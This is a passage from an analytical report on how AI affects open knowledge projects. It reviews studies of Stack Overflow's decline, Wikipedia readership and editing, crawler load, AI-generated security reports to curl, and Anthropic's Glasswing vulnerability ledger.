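Advanced questions fell by almost 90% and the others by about 98%. These figures are rough, because Han and colleagues measured the share of advanced questions only for Python, and only through November 2025. But even if every question in December 2025 had been advanced, there would still have been only a fifth as many advanced questions as in 2022.

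The shares are also uncertain. Han and colleagues had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, 30 for each day of the five years they studied. Four people graded 324 questions, and the researchers checked the model against only the 124 on which all four agreed, so the check used the clearest cases. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in posted code, rose by only 4.9% relative to its earlier trend. Questions probably became harder on average, but perhaps by less than the model's grades suggest.

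The pattern by topic is consistent with AI being a cause. Easy questions disappeared mostly from subjects on which Stack Overflow already had a large archive, which gave models plenty of text to learn from. Rarely discussed subjects came to make up a larger share of questions. Han and colleagues found no such shift when they ran the same test on 2019 to 2022.

### Did the askers start answering?

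In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) tracked individual users rather than questions, and classified them by their posts in the year before ChatGPT. Users with at least ten posts counted as habitual askers if at least 80% of those posts were questions, and as habitual answerers if at least 80% were answers. Of 926,739 users, only 11,324 qualified as askers and 20,650 as answerers.

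After ChatGPT's release, the askers posted fewer questions and more answers. Their average rose by about 0.18 answers per user per week, from about 1.1, while the habitual answerers' average fell by about 0.22, from about 3.8. The askers' answers also came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped people who had wanted to contribute but lacked the knowledge or confidence. However, the proportion of the askers' answers that questioners accepted fell by 2 percentage points, while the proportion for habitual answerers rose.

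But the number of askers who also posted at least one answer fell from 7,308 in the year before the release to 3,413 in the year after. The 2,802 who answered in both years did not become more active, averaging 2.77 answers before and 2.75 after. The group's average can rise even as the community gets weaker. Here it rose from about 2.2 to 2.7 because the 4,506 who stopped answering had averaged only 1.83, and 611 fairly active new answerers joined.

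The study also can't show how much of this ChatGPT caused. It compares each group with a projection of that group's earlier trend, and the ban on AI-written posts began at almost the same time as ChatGPT's release. Kim and colleagues also chose people because they had been active in the year before the release, and some of them would have become less active the next year anyway.

### Why nobody can repeat the 2023 comparison

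Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that updating their estimate with data for 2026 wouldn't work, because all four comparison sites are now exposed to AI too. AI models have become strong at mathematics, and capable models, including open-weight ones, are available in Russia and China.

Suppose AI cut posts by 90% on Stack Overflow and by 80% on the mathematics sites. For every 100 posts there would have been without AI, 10 remain on Stack Overflow and 20 on the mathematics sites. The method would use 20 as the level without AI, so it would attribute only the drop from 20 to 10 to AI and estimate a 50% effect. If AI had cut posts by 90% everywhere, the method would find no effect.

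Han and colleagues instead projected the earlier trend forward and found that by November 2025, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below the projection. This method avoids contaminated comparison sites, but the estimate includes the effects of everything else that happened to Stack Overflow in those three years. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to the 2023 moderators' strike and later changes to the rules on AI content, and concludes that the change since 2022 can't be attributed to AI alone.

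### Moderation and a full archive

Many former users blame the moderators. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an essay by a former contributor, dates the start of the decline to about 2014 and says the site became quicker at removing duplicates and low-quality questions around then. A newcomer's question might be closed within minutes, with a link to an eight-year-old discussion of a somewhat different problem. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or given unexplained downvotes. In 2018 a Stack Overflow vice-president conceded that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist".

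Moderation is a good explanation for the slow decline before 2022 and the many deleted questions, but a poor one for the sudden drop in the winter of 2022–23, because the site had been strict for years. The moderators' strike can't explain that drop either, since it began in June 2023, just after del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data end. According to the essay, researchers who interviewed 14 people about the strike traced it to a long decline in how the company consulted its volunteers, with AI as the final trigger.

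The number of new questions may also have fallen because many had already been answered. Stack Overflow holds about 24 million questions, and a programmer who finds an existing answer doesn't need to ask. In a 2026 blog post about Oh's article, the programmer J. Pluimers writes that people had already asked many of the fundamental questions, that few new languages had become popular, and that much discussion had moved to GitHub. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* quotes a reader who thinks younger programmers prefer video.

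Popular languages could also have lost more questions because the archive already answered most of them, so that pattern isn't evidence for AI alone. But people would still visit a full archive to read it, and Burtch and colleagues found that visits fell too. An archive also fills up gradually, which doesn't explain why the decline went from about 8% a year to 73%.

AI use grew as public programming questions fell. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of the developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited the site less often for simple questions, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026). If anything, these surveys understate the shift, because people who have stopped using Stack Overflow are less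 likely to take part.

Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, which is a high estimate of the earlier decline because the pandemic had raised the starting point. If the older causes had continued to reduce questions at that rate, people would have asked roughly 817,000 in 2025, but they asked 108,981. AI is the only known change that was large enough, and came at the right time, to explain most of the gap.

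AI might not have had the same effect on a healthier site. Pluimers' charts show that Stack Overflow had been receiving fewer than one answer per question since about 2020. Askers and answerers each have less reason to stay when the other group leaves, so a moderate initial loss can grow into a much larger one. Years of strict moderation had already given people reasons to leave when ChatGPT became available as an alternative. Because moderation and ChatGPT each made the other's effect larger, there is no single correct percentage of the collapse to attribute to AI.

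## Are Wikipedia and open-source projects losing readers and contributors?

On Stack Overflow, people who turn to a chatbot are often the ones who would have posted the question, so losing a visitor can immediately mean losing a post. Most Wikipedia readers never edit it, and most users of an open-source program never change its code, so if AI harms these projects by drawing readers away, it does so in more steps. There is good evidence for the first step, the loss of visits, but much less for the later ones.

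### The paradox of reuse

Around 2015, Google began answering some searches with boxes of text taken from Wikipedia, often without naming the source. Someone who wanted the date of a battle could read it in the box and never open the article. This raised a worry that became known as the paradox of reuse: the more a site's content is reused elsewhere, the more the site may lose the visits that bring it contributors and money.

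Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, describes three ways visits sustain Wikipedia. Visitors see donation banners. Some notice a mistake, click "edit" and become contributors. Editors keep going partly because they know people read their work. Henner, a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, adds that Wikipedia's content probably reaches more people than ever through search engines and AI assistants, but that editors don't see those readers and the Foundation can't ask them for money.

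Early evidence came from an experiment published in 2017 by Connor McMahon, Isaac Johnson and Brent Hecht, who used a browser extension to change what participants saw on Google's results pages. They found that the two sites depended on each other. Google gave worse results for many queries without Wikipedia's content, and Wikipedia got a large part of its readers from Google. Google sent fewer readers when it displayed Wikipedia's content directly, so a redesign of its results pages could reduce Wikipedia's readership.

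Vincent and Pham write that search engines had a fairly simple remedy, which was to credit Wikipedia again and make the link easy to see. The first chatbots undid this by giving no links. Many now search the web and cite pages, but AI products take visits from Wikipedia both by using its text without credit and by competing for people's attention. A link helps with the first problem but does little about the second, since someone who already has the answer has no need to click. Henner cites Stanford research in which people clicked through from AI chatbots 0.33% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Google Search.

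### Wikipedia's readers, newcomers and money

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, as the Pew Research Center notes in an article on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary. The Foundation found the decline after improving its detection of bots, some of which it had been counting as people. It blamed chatbots and search engines that answer questions without sending people to the site, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) called the decline in page views and Google referrals "a structural shift".

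Over a longer period, the different measures have not moved together.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human page views, all Wikimedia projects | 2016 to 2025 | 194 billion to 177 billion a year (−9%) |
| New accounts | 2016 to 2025 | 317,000 to 202,000 a month (−36%) |
| New active editors | 2019 to 2024 | −20% |
| Foundation revenue, mostly donations | Year to June 2023 to year to June 2024 | $180 million to $185 million (+3%) |

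The figures for page views and new accounts come from Henner. If views fell by 8% in 2025 alone, most of the 9% decline since 2016 is recent, although the 8% covers only part of a year. Henner also cites commercial estimates from Similarweb, which show a much larger drop of 23% between 2022 and 2025, but they count visits rather than page views. Page views can fall even while people are still reading. They dropped and stayed lower after Wikipedia let desktop users preview a linked article without opening it.

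The decline in newcomers began before ChatGPT. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate Contributor metrics growth in Wikidata (and Commons)* (2025), a note on the Foundation's task tracker, dates the fall in new active editors to 2021. It also records slight year-over-year growth in May, June and July 2025, and growth in several contributor measures on Wikidata and the media archive Wikimedia Commons that November. The three months of slight growth came in the same year that the Foundation reported its drop in readers, though they don't amount to a recovery.

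Henner also found that edits rose by 37% between 2016 and 2025, and interprets this as a shrinking group of volunteers working harder. The essay's evidence is that edits per new user have more than doubled. But this ratio divides everybody's edits by the number of new accounts, so it can double without any newcomer editing more. It also doesn't measure the number of established editors.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* gives better evidence that the work is concentrated. Editing on English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, and the most active 1% of editors have since done a growing share of the work on articles and most kinds of discussion page. The study reports analysing 18.2 billion edits, but English Wikipedia reached its billionth edit only in 2021, so the direction of these trends is more reliable than their size.

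Henner thinks AI has worsened Wikipedia's troubles but doubts that it is the main cause. Henner argues that younger people prefer short fragments to articles, and that most new internet users live in countries whose languages Wikipedia covers badly. The shift to phones also matters, since mobile devices grew from 62% of traffic in 2016 to 74% in 2025. These explanations fit the long decline in new accounts better than AI does, but they don't explain why page views fell by 8% in a single year.

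Donation figures are the hardest to interpret. The head of Wikimedia Norway said in July 2026 that AI search undermines Wikipedia's model, according to Digi.no's *KI-søk kan true Wikipedias modell*. The Wikimedia Foundation's revenue was still growing in the first full financial year after ChatGPT's release, but that year ended before Google's AI summaries had spread widely and before readership fell in 2025. The Foundation can also email past donors, so it could lose visitors for some time before donations fell much.

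### Did AI take the readers?

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia from 2021 to the start of 2024. ChatGPT was available to most speakers of six of the languages, including English and Arabic. The other six, including Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese, are spoken mainly in countries where it was banned or unavailable for most of that time. The study used a regression to measure how engagement with each edition changed after ChatGPT's launch, allowing for seasons and long-term trends.

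Wikipedia page views rose in five of the six languages with ChatGPT, including by 7.5% in English and 18% in Arabic. They also rose in five of the six without it, usually by more. The unweighted average of the estimates is about 8% for the first group and 15% for the second, so ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth without causing a fall. But the groups differ in many other ways, and Reeves and colleagues could not account for national events that send people to an encyclopaedia. Page views also fell slightly in Russian, the largest edition in the second group, though that decline could be chance.

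The study found no clear effect on editing. Edits on English Wikipedia rose by an estimated 5%, but the p-value implies a 95% range from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 21%. This rules out a collapse like Stack Overflow's, but a smaller decline is still possible.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* that such totals hide differences between articles. They collected popular pages from English Wikipedia and kept the 2,206 created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, write an article for each title and scored how closely it resembled the real one. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, reading and editing should have fallen most for the articles it could imitate best.

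In their first six months, articles that resembled ChatGPT's version lost about 29,000 views a month relative to other articles. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. For articles more than ten months old, the effect on edits was close to zero.

Activity on the similar articles hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, while it rose on the dissimilar ones, so the gap could reflect unusual interest in the dissimilar articles rather than a loss on the similar ones. GPT-3.5's training data also ended in September 2021, before editors had created most of the articles in the six-month comparison. Many of these presumably covered events missing from that data. For those articles, a high similarity score may mean only that the text was easy to guess from the title, which gives readers little reason to prefer ChatGPT.

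Google's AI Overviews, which place a written answer above the search results, offer a cleaner test. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compares almost 500,000 English articles with their German versions.

| Average monthly visits from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
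|---|---|---|---|
| English article | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German version | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Search visits to both English and German Wikipedia articles fell, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole English decline. The German articles kept 89.2% of their visits, while the English articles kept 84.3%. Since 0.843 ÷ 0.892 is about 0.945, the estimated effect of AI Overviews is a loss of about 5.5% of English search visits. A similar comparison with French gave a loss of 4.8%.

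About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole effect, their search visits fell by around 13%. The actual drop was probably smaller, because Google introduced the summaries in other countries during the same months. In total, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate a loss of 100 million search visits a month. Based on Pew's averages for the past decade, that is a little over 1% of English Wikipedia's page views, though each lost visit may have included several pages.

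Like the Stack Overflow comparison, this one assumes that the two readerships would otherwise have moved in parallel. A test using March 2024 as a false arrival date for the summaries found no effect, as it should. But the estimate isn't very robust. It can't be distinguished from zero if unrelated causes moved the two readerships apart after May by more than 40% of the largest earlier change between them. The estimate also depends on which language is used for comparison, since Japanese articles gave a loss of 16.5% over a shorter period.

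Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as a measure. Referrals don't show whether searchers were satisfied, but visits are the right measure for the paradox of reuse, because a satisfied searcher who stays on Google never sees Wikipedia's donation banner or edit button. Although Wikipedia is among the sources that AI summaries cite most often, those links evidently didn't make up for the lost visits.

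These studies disagree less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. Reeves and colleagues measured all page views in ChatGPT's first year, when few people used it as an encyclopaedia. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured only search visits, a year later, after Google had begun showing AI answers to people who hadn't asked for them. The studies conflict mainly over editing. Lyu and colleagues found a possible decline among new articles, while Reeves and colleagues found none overall. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes this research as mixed on readership, with muted effects on editing.

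AI might also attract editors. In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), newcomers said that language models had encouraged them to edit, and experienced editors said the models had helped them take on unfamiliar topics. Interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Getting this kind of help may also have become harder on English Wikipedia, whose editors decided in March 2026 to block AI-written content.

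### Tailwind's missing customers

Tailwind CSS is a free, open-source toolkit for designing web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, makes money by selling ready-made page components, which customers mostly discover while reading the free documentation. In January 2026 its founder, Adam Wathan, wrote that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though more people were using Tailwind than ever. The company had just laid off three quarters of its engineers.

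This closely resembles the paradox of reuse. Coding assistants write Tailwind so well that programmers can use it without opening the documentation, where they would have seen the advertisements. But lost visits explain only part of the lost revenue. Traffic fell by 40% and revenue by 80%, so each visit brought in only a third of what it used to. The most likely reason is that assistants can also write the kind of component that Tailwind sells. If so, a link back to the documentation would have solved the loss of visits but not the competition with Tailwind's product.

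Tailwind's downloads may have risen without more people depending on it, since automated systems also download packages and a coding agent may install one that its user never chose. The figures also come from one company, which may have had other difficulties. Still, they show that a project can become more widely used while the business paying for its upkeep shrinks.

### More code, and perhaps more contributors

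Activity elsewhere in open source is growing very fast. GitHub's *Octoverse* report for 2025 counted more than 36 million new accounts in a year and about 121 million new repositories, the folders where projects keep their code. *From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that code changes on GitHub were on course to rise from about 1 billion in 2025 to 14 billion in 2026.

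Most of the fourteenfold increase in one year must come from AI tools that produce more changes per person, since the number of programmers can't have grown that much. Many repositories are also private, abandoned or useful only to their owner. The totals are good evidence that people are starting more projects, but weak evidence of how many people help with projects that others rely on.

Fang and colleagues found 1,356 repositories whose developers had published their conversations with coding assistants, and examined 608 that had been on GitHub before their first recorded AI chat. A commit is a saved set of changes, an issue is a public report of a bug or a request, and a pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can accept.

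| Average per project | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Commits a month | 19.2 | 7.7 |
| Issues as a share of new issues and pull requests | 29.6% | 19.2% |
| Days to resolve an issue | 10.5 | 29.4 |

The rise in contributors is encouraging but fragile, since the typical project had a single contributor both before and after. In a subgroup of 114 larger and older projects, the average share of contributors who were active fell from 88% to 74%. This result matters more for the commons because these projects are closer to the kind of software that other people build on.

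The drop in commits also doesn't show that AI slowed the projects down, because new projects tend to start with a rush of work and then go quiet, and there was no comparison group of similar projects without AI. When Fang and colleagues allowed for earlier trends and the age of each project, the larger projects showed a short burst of activity followed by a decline, but the estimated change in the full sample was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The move from issues to pull requests may mean that people are asking an assistant about problems instead of reporting them publicly, much as they stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow. However, the number of issues showed no reliable change once the researchers allowed for trends.

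Fang and colleagues describe a more encouraging study by Song and co-authors, which found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, increased productivity and the number of developers taking part in open-source projects, though projects may take longer to integrate the new code. The evidence suggests that more people are writing open-source code, but there is no sign that more are reviewing it. In Fang and colleagues' sample, the same few participants continued to do the reviewing and discussion.

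### How long could editors lag behind readers?

Wikipedia's loss of readers has not yet produced a visible loss of editors. The fall in newcomers started too early for AI to have caused it, and it paused just as readership dropped. English Wikipedia also lost editors for years after 2007 while its audience was still growing, so the number of editors depends on many things besides the number of readers. But even if the paradox of reuse is correct, a loss of editors should lag behind the loss of readers, because Wikipedia recruits editors slowly and keeps some of them for a long time.

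Suppose Wikipedia has 1,000 regular editors, of whom a fixed share leave each year, and just enough readers become editors to replace them. If Eₜ is the number of editors in year t, q the share who leave, V the number of visits and r the number of new editors per visit, then

Eₜ₊₁ = (1 − q) × Eₜ + r × V

If visits fall by 8% and stay at that level, the number of editors will eventually fall by 8% too, from 1,000 to 920. How soon this happens depends on how quickly editors leave.

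| Time since the fall in visits | Editors if 10% leave each year | Editors if 50% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 992 | 960 |
| 3 years | 978 | 930 |
| 10 years | 948 | 920 |

Most of the loss would appear within three years among casual editors, who come and go. Barely a quarter of it would appear in that time among a loyal core, and methods like those of Reeves and colleagues could not distinguish a 2% decline from ordinary variation. The number of newcomers would fall first, while the total number of edits would be one of the last figures to show the damage, because the core makes most of the edits. On this reasoning, data from 2026 and 2027 should show whether the 8% fall in readers has reduced recruitment, but the effect on experienced editors might not be clear until the 2030s.

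The example assumes that editors don't care how many people read their work. If they do, they could react much sooner. In 2005 China blocked access to Chinese Wikipedia, and the economists Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu found that contributors outside the country, who could still edit freely, cut their contributions by 43% on average. The block removed fellow editors as well as readers, and did so overnight, so an 8% decline in page views, which an editor may not even notice, should have a far milder effect. But the Chinese case shows that volunteers can respond to a smaller audience within months, before a fall in recruitment has much effect on their numbers.

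## What do AI crawlers and machine-written submissions cost open projects?

AI has increased the demands on server capacity and reviewers' time, the rival parts of the commons. A project can therefore run short of volunteers' time even if it keeps all its volunteers.

### Why a crawler costs more than a reader

The Wikimedia Foundation keeps copies of recently requested pages in regional data centres close to its readers, a technique called caching. If a region has no copy of a page, the request goes to a core data centre, which costs more. If 1,000 people in one region read the same article, the core data centre supplies it once, and the regional centre answers the other 999 requests from its copy. If a crawler instead requests 1,000 articles that hardly anybody reads, the core data centre may have to supply all of them.

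Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By these figures, a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. The figures cover all bots, including those that don't collect training data.

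Bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had also grown by 50% since January 2024. Mueller and colleagues attribute this largely to bots gathering pictures for AI models. The extra traffic leaves less capacity for surges in human traffic. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 election debate, and network traffic doubled. Some of the Foundation's internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

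The Foundation may have caused part of this problem. Developers can download Wikipedia's text in bulk, which reduces the load on its servers. But a contributor to The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, replied to the post that Wikimedia Commons, which holds 144 million media files, had not had a public bulk download for over a decade. The Foundation's revised rules asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. A complete copy would take almost six years at that speed if the average file were 4 megabytes. Mueller answered that crawlers also take material that the Foundation offers in bulk, because companies want tools that work on any website. A bulk download of Commons would therefore help considerate developers but probably wouldn't stop other crawlers.

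### Libraries and museums

In April 2025 the GLAM-E Lab, which works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums, asked institutions about traffic to their online collections. Weinberg's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* describes the 43 responses and 17 follow-up interviews. Traffic had grown at 39 institutions. Of these, 27 blamed bots and another seven thought bots might be responsible. The survey was presented as a study of AI-related bots, but its question about the cause of the growth mentioned only bots in general. Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with problems were more likely to respond. For both reasons, the survey can't show what share of collections AI crawlers have harmed.

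A server that normally runs at 20% of its capacity can handle twice the traffic without anyone noticing, but one that reaches 100% may stop responding. Many of the bots arrived in bursts. One collection usually had about 500 visits a day but, about once a month, received around 10,000 in a single day. A burst that a large museum might not notice can take a small archive offline.

Most institutions had no warning because they had never counted bots. One recorded a million visits in March 2025, but only 125,000 remained after it filtered out suspected bots. Many crawlers ignored robots.txt, a file that lists pages bots should avoid. Firewalls and commercial bot filters worked better but sometimes blocked legitimate users, including a school. One company that hosts collections raised its customers' fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic.

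In July, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) published a position paper by people who run open projects, including Wikipedia and the food database Open Food Facts. An accompanying playbook sorts possible defences into six layers, from technical barriers to law and institutions. It treats technical barriers as only a first line of defence. This fits the institutions' experience, since few expected their own measures to keep working for long.

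### Better reports, more work

Filtering submissions is harder, because reviewers often have to read a submission to judge its worth. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its maintainers invite people to report security flaws and used to pay for confirmed ones. During 2025 they received a growing number of false reports generated with AI. They asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but people soon stopped admitting to it. Banning offenders didn't work either, since anyone could open a new account. The maintainers stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

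The false reports had almost disappeared by spring. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, mainly credits better AI tools and notes that many other projects saw the same change (Elektroniktidningen, *New problem*). Ending the payments may have helped, but it can't explain the improvement in other projects.

The number of reports to curl kept growing. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put it at about double the 2025 rate. Of those reports, 15–16% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports. A month later, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024 (Stenberg, *The pressure*, 2026). On one day in May it received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026.

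An accurate report of a flaw can take more work to handle than a false one. A maintainer who confirms a flaw must also write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, and publish a warning. For example, rejecting a false report might take one hour, while dealing with a real flaw might take eight.

| Reports a week | Real flaws | Hours of work | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, mostly false | 1 | 27 | 27 |
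| 20, half of them real | 10 | 90 | 9 |

When most reports are false, a team with 40 hours a week can handle all of them and fix one flaw. With the better reports, it fixes more than four flaws a week but falls behind by about 11 reports. The software improves faster, but the maintainers are under more pressure. Most of the time spent on false reports is wasted, while a backlog of good ones means the project has too few people to use the help it is getting.

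Real problems also differ in importance. In November 2026 curl received 45 reports at once from OSS Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's models to search open-source code for security flaws. Stenberg describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Maintainers' verdict | OSS Scanner's reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
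| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

So 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, but most overstated its importance. Many of the problems AI finds in curl arise only from odd combinations of options that no user is likely to try. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure.

Maintainers can't ignore AI-written reports, though. In September, a researcher at Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. Under rare conditions, the flaw could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Curl's maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

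### Thousands of flaws awaiting repair

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic has used its models since April 2026 to search for flaws in important software. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analyzed Anthropic's public ledger, which covers 7,349 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic had counted by 2 November (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

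| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. The higher figure includes patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report, so it better measures how many flaws have been fixed.

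Many of the reports were also recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 4,613 additions to the ledger since early September, compared with 15 additional fixes. Duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 over the same period, slightly more than in Poireault's count. A long queue predictably produces duplicates, because other people can find the same flaw while the first report waits.

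VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, presents Glasswing as overhyped. It notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. The low count is reassuring about the harm so far, but the findings can still have value, since the purpose of finding flaws early is to fix them before anyone exploits them.

Checking is slow for Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. According to Poireault, the company has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Those maintainers agreed to take over the checking, but unlike Anthropic, their projects often can't hire people to do it.

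Maintainers may also face more time pressure. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and described 90 days as the standard period before a finder discloses a flaw. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period would push projects to warn users sooner but give overloaded teams less time to write a patch before attackers learn the details.

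The flood could be temporary. A developer of the network program HAProxy, commenting on Stenberg's April post, thought AI was clearing out old bugs, some more than ten years old, and that later releases would need fewer emergency fixes. But programmers keep adding new bugs, and AI keeps getting better at finding them. In October, Stenberg expected no relief for at least several months.

### Papers and encyclopaedia articles

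arXiv is a free archive where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose in October to 42,152, then a record (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

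The record doesn't prove that the limit failed, because October's total might have been even higher without it. The limit restrains only people who would have submitted more than two papers, so the total can still rise if more people submit one or two each. But a numerical limit applies regardless of quality, so a mathematician must hold back a third important result even though someone else can post two thin papers.

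English Wikipedia's editors now prohibit nearly all contributions written with the help of language models, because so many were unacceptable, according to Williams. AI can produce a fluent paragraph with references in seconds, but an editor may need an hour to check whether the references support it. The ban lets editors remove such text without checking every sentence, but it also excludes accurate text and works only when editors can recognise AI writing.

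Curl couldn't safely adopt the same rule, because rejecting a correct security report would leave a flaw in the program that an attacker might find. An encyclopaedia loses less by rejecting a correct paragraph, because somebody else can write it later.

Williams compares AI-written submissions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a server with requests, because the submissions overwhelm reviewers. The comparison fits the effect on reviewers, but Williams mostly blames low-quality "slop", which was the main problem for curl in 2025 and no longer is. Better AI removed most of the false reports without reducing the reviewers' workload, so projects can't count on improvements in AI to solve their shortage of reviewers.

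### Who does the extra work?

People who look for flaws use their own resources to find them, but the project usually has to fix them. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on security reports and worried about the health of the other maintainers. He asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, though he didn't expect much to change.

Curl's maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) describes their relief at having time for new features and holidays again. No emergency occurred. The maintainers had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break, but no additional companies bought support contracts. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Free riding would also explain the lack of new contracts, since companies get curl's security fixes whether they pay or not.

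The pause gave people a rest but didn't reduce the number of flaws. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that the change doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw. It will help only if enough outsiders join in.

Finders can also do more of the work themselves. Cornelißen's own project, KIberschutz, checks each AI finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. These figures are self-reported and come from a small project, and the flaws may have been easier to fix than those Anthropic reported. The security company Aisle has worked with curl in a similar way. Its AI-assisted searches led to 35 published vulnerabilities, and its employees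 also contributed several dozen changes to curl's code. Stenberg describes the cooperation as entirely positive.

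## Can society lose when better AI shrinks the commons?

The article in the earlier example costs its author 200 to write, is worth 500 in total to its 1,000 readers, and earns the author 250 from their visits. Suppose 60% of those readers would instead get its content through an AI model. The remaining 400 visits would earn the author 100, which is less than the cost of writing the article, so the author wouldn't write it. Society would lose 300, the article's value to readers minus the cost of writing it, even though each reader had good reason to choose the more convenient source.

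A better model can make this loss larger. If the content is worth 0.70 instead of 0.50 to each person who reads it through AI, the article would be worth 620 in total but would still earn its author only 100. The article could still get written if AI lowered the author's costs below 100, since the 400 visitors would then cover them. It could also get written if each of the 600 AI readers brought the author about 0.17, two thirds of what a visitor brings.

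The loss takes time to appear because old articles remain useful. Suppose each article draws the same number of readers every year for ten years, then goes out of date. A community keeps 100 articles current by writing ten a year, but stops writing when AI arrives.

| Year | Current articles | Value to readers | Cost of writing | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year before AI | 100 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
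| First year with AI | 100 | 6,200 | 0 | 6,200 |
| Fourth year | 70 | 4,340 | 0 | 4,340 |
| Seventh year | 40 | 2,480 | 0 | 2,480 |

Society is better off for six years and worse off from the seventh, so a survey in the early years would show only gains. The example crudely assumes that all authors care only about visits and that AI does not help them write. Economists have built models that relax some of these assumptions.

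### Software that nobody visits

*Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to open-source packages, the ready-made components programmers use to build software. In vibe coding, an AI agent chooses the packages and assembles the program, and the user may never learn which ones it used.

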